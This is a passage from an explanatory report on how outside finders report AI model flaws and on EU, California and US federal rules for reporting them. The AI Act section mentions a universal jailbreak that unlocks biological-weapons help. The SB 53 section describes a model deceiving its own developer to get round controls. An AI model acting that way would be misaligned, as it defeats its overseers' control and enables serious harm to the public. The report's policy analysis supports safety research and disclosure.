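This matters most for child sexual abuse material. In many countries, producing or possessing it is a crime even if the images are synthetic and the person only wanted to test a safeguard. A finder should never try to produce it, even if a programme's terms allow it. If a model produces it unexpectedly, the finder should stop testing and contact the specialist reporting body in their country, without forwarding the material to the developer or a colleague. FLARE-AI refuses such reports because of the same legal danger. The finder can still tell the developer which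 model and version were involved, but should first ask the reporting body or a lawyer what the message may contain.

As a result, outsiders can do the least testing on one of the worst things an image model can produce. Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish clear rules for this testing and, where appropriate, offer a safe harbour against prosecution. They think this protection may have to be written into law to be reliable.

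Other people's personal data needs similar care, though the rules are less absolute. Under the proposed researcher commitments, a finder whose test exposes private data should stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

### What developers must report in the EU and California

The main reporting rules apply to different products, but nearly all of them depend on something having already gone wrong.

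| Rule | What triggers a report | A reported behaviour that nobody has exploited |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Not covered unless the harm or breach has already happened |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | No incident report, but the code of practice may require an updated risk assessment |
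| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Almost never covered |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, such as an app that customers install. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. If no such measure becomes available, as may happen with a weakness that nobody can fix, the final report never falls due.

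"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A finder's own tests don't meet that definition. Even a jailbreak that criminals use every day might not qualify, because it is unclear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act. A chatbot available only through a website may fall outside the Act.

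The Act may help finders more in other ways. It lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability in a covered product to a national response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. A small developer selling an app in Europe could then no longer leave finders to guess where to send reports, though it could still say the address is not for jailbreaks.

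#### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

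A jailbreak that a finder has only tested has led to none of these. Nor has a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, until somebody follows the advice and is seriously hurt. But hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and a hiring tool that has marked down one group of applicants may already have breached anti-discrimination law, even though nobody attacked it. A finder who can show that an employer used the tool on real applicants should say so prominently, because that could turn a complaint about model quality into a reportable incident.

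Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also asks developers to update the risk assessment they send to the AI Office if something materially undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do that before anyone misused it. This is probably the closest EU rule to a duty to report an unexploited behaviour, but the developer is the first to judge whether its case still holds.

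Signatories of the code also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The signatories' disclosure procedures may not block publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. This comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for, and the time limit is better than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty terms. But the promise is written for evaluators the developer gives access to, so it may not protect a pharmacist who comes across a dangerous answer by chance. It also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

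#### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception that appears in a test designed to bring it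 out doesn't count, although that is how an outside finder would normally discover it.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents under SB 53 through the same state office. They have to explain why the event qualifies, so the channel doesn't solve the problem of an ignored jailbreak report. If Barton-Cooper had written to California about the jailbreak that xAI never properly acknowledged, his worrying test result would not have counted as an incident. The channel would become useful if he learned that somebody had used the jailbreak in an attack with catastrophic consequences.

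FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and would override state laws on developing frontier models. The bill is a discussion draft and has no legal effect yet.

### H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act

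H.R. 9333, a smaller federal bill, deals directly with flaws that haven't yet caused harm. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 35–0 a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw almost exactly as FLARE-AI does, so a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm. The definition would cover a jailbreak, a dangerous dose recommendation and a biased hiring tool.

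Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking these flaws. It would bring together companies, academics and civil society groups to agree definitions, develop measures of severity, and work out when it is appropriate to publish a flaw. NIST would also set up a national database or adapt an existing one, and could have a university maintain it. NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database for ordinary software, and the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross presents the bill as a way to create something similar for AI.

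The bill's main benefit for finders is official recognition that a behaviour can be worth recording even if it isn't a security vulnerability. But developers wouldn't have to answer reports, fix anything or tell their competitors. The text contains no safe harbour, so someone who submitted a jailbreak to the database could still lose the account they used to find it. Ross's office describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose weaknesses in their own models. The amended text is broader, but leaves NIST to decide how outsiders would take part. NIST would have three years to report to Congress on the results.

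The bill may not get that far. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), still listed it at the committee stage in August, and there is no sign of a House vote since. A similar bill in 2024 passed the same committee by voice vote five days after its introduction, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no vote by the full House. H.R. 9333 will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

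### Does fear of liability keep developers silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers don't acknowledge reports because they fear lawsuits. This suspicion has some legal basis, since proof that a developer ignored a warning usually helps a negligence claim.

Lawmakers seem to think liability discourages openness. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would renew a 2015 law that protects organisations from liability when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents. Another bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and bar civil or criminal liability based on its findings. These proposals concern companies that share what they know, so they are weak evidence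 about why a company would ignore an email from a stranger.

Not replying to a report also gives a developer little protection, because the finder has a copy of the message and the developer's server has probably logged its arrival. xAI's automatic reply to Barton-Cooper shows that the report reached its system. A developer that replies "Thank you, we have received your report" admits nothing about whether the report is right. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it and disagreed.

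Developers facing similar legal risks behave differently, which suggests that fear of lawsuits isn't the main cause. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports, while xAI fixed the eavesdropping flaw but apparently ignored the jailbreak. A shortage of staff who handle model behaviour, or a belief that jailbreaks aren't worth answering, explains that pattern at least as well. Reputation may matter too. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that few companies help outsiders test their systems "for fear of exposing flaws in their products", which could refer to bad press as easily as lawsuits. After Amazon's finding led the government to force Claude Fable 5 offline, developers may also worry about what officials will do with a report.

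Liability could still affect what developers write in their replies. A cautious lawyer might let engineers acknowledge a report but forbid them to confirm that a jailbreak works. That would fit the vague answers finders complain about, but only internal documents or staff testimony could show how often it happens.

#### What a reporting duty would change

A duty to report only after serious harm would not cover most of these reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would apply earlier, giving developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous discoveries, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. These discoveries include capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that unlocked such a capability might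 have to be reported before anyone had used it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9477, has been with a House committee since 25 June.

Counting the seven days from when the developer discovers the problem could make developers' silence worse, though, because a developer would gain time by not reading its mail. If a finder's email arrives on day 0 and nobody opens it until day 40, the developer can argue that its report isn't due until day 47. If the seven days started when the email arrived, the report would be due on day 7 and ignoring the email would itself be a breach.

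Seven days from arrival is too short to investigate every message, and a public mailbox receives many baseless ones. It would be more workable to require developers to acknowledge a report within a few days, keep a record of it and give a reasoned answer by a later date. The law could also stop claimants from using the acknowledgement itself as an admission of fault. That would remove any legal reason for silence without excusing a developer that confirmed a danger and then did nothing about it.
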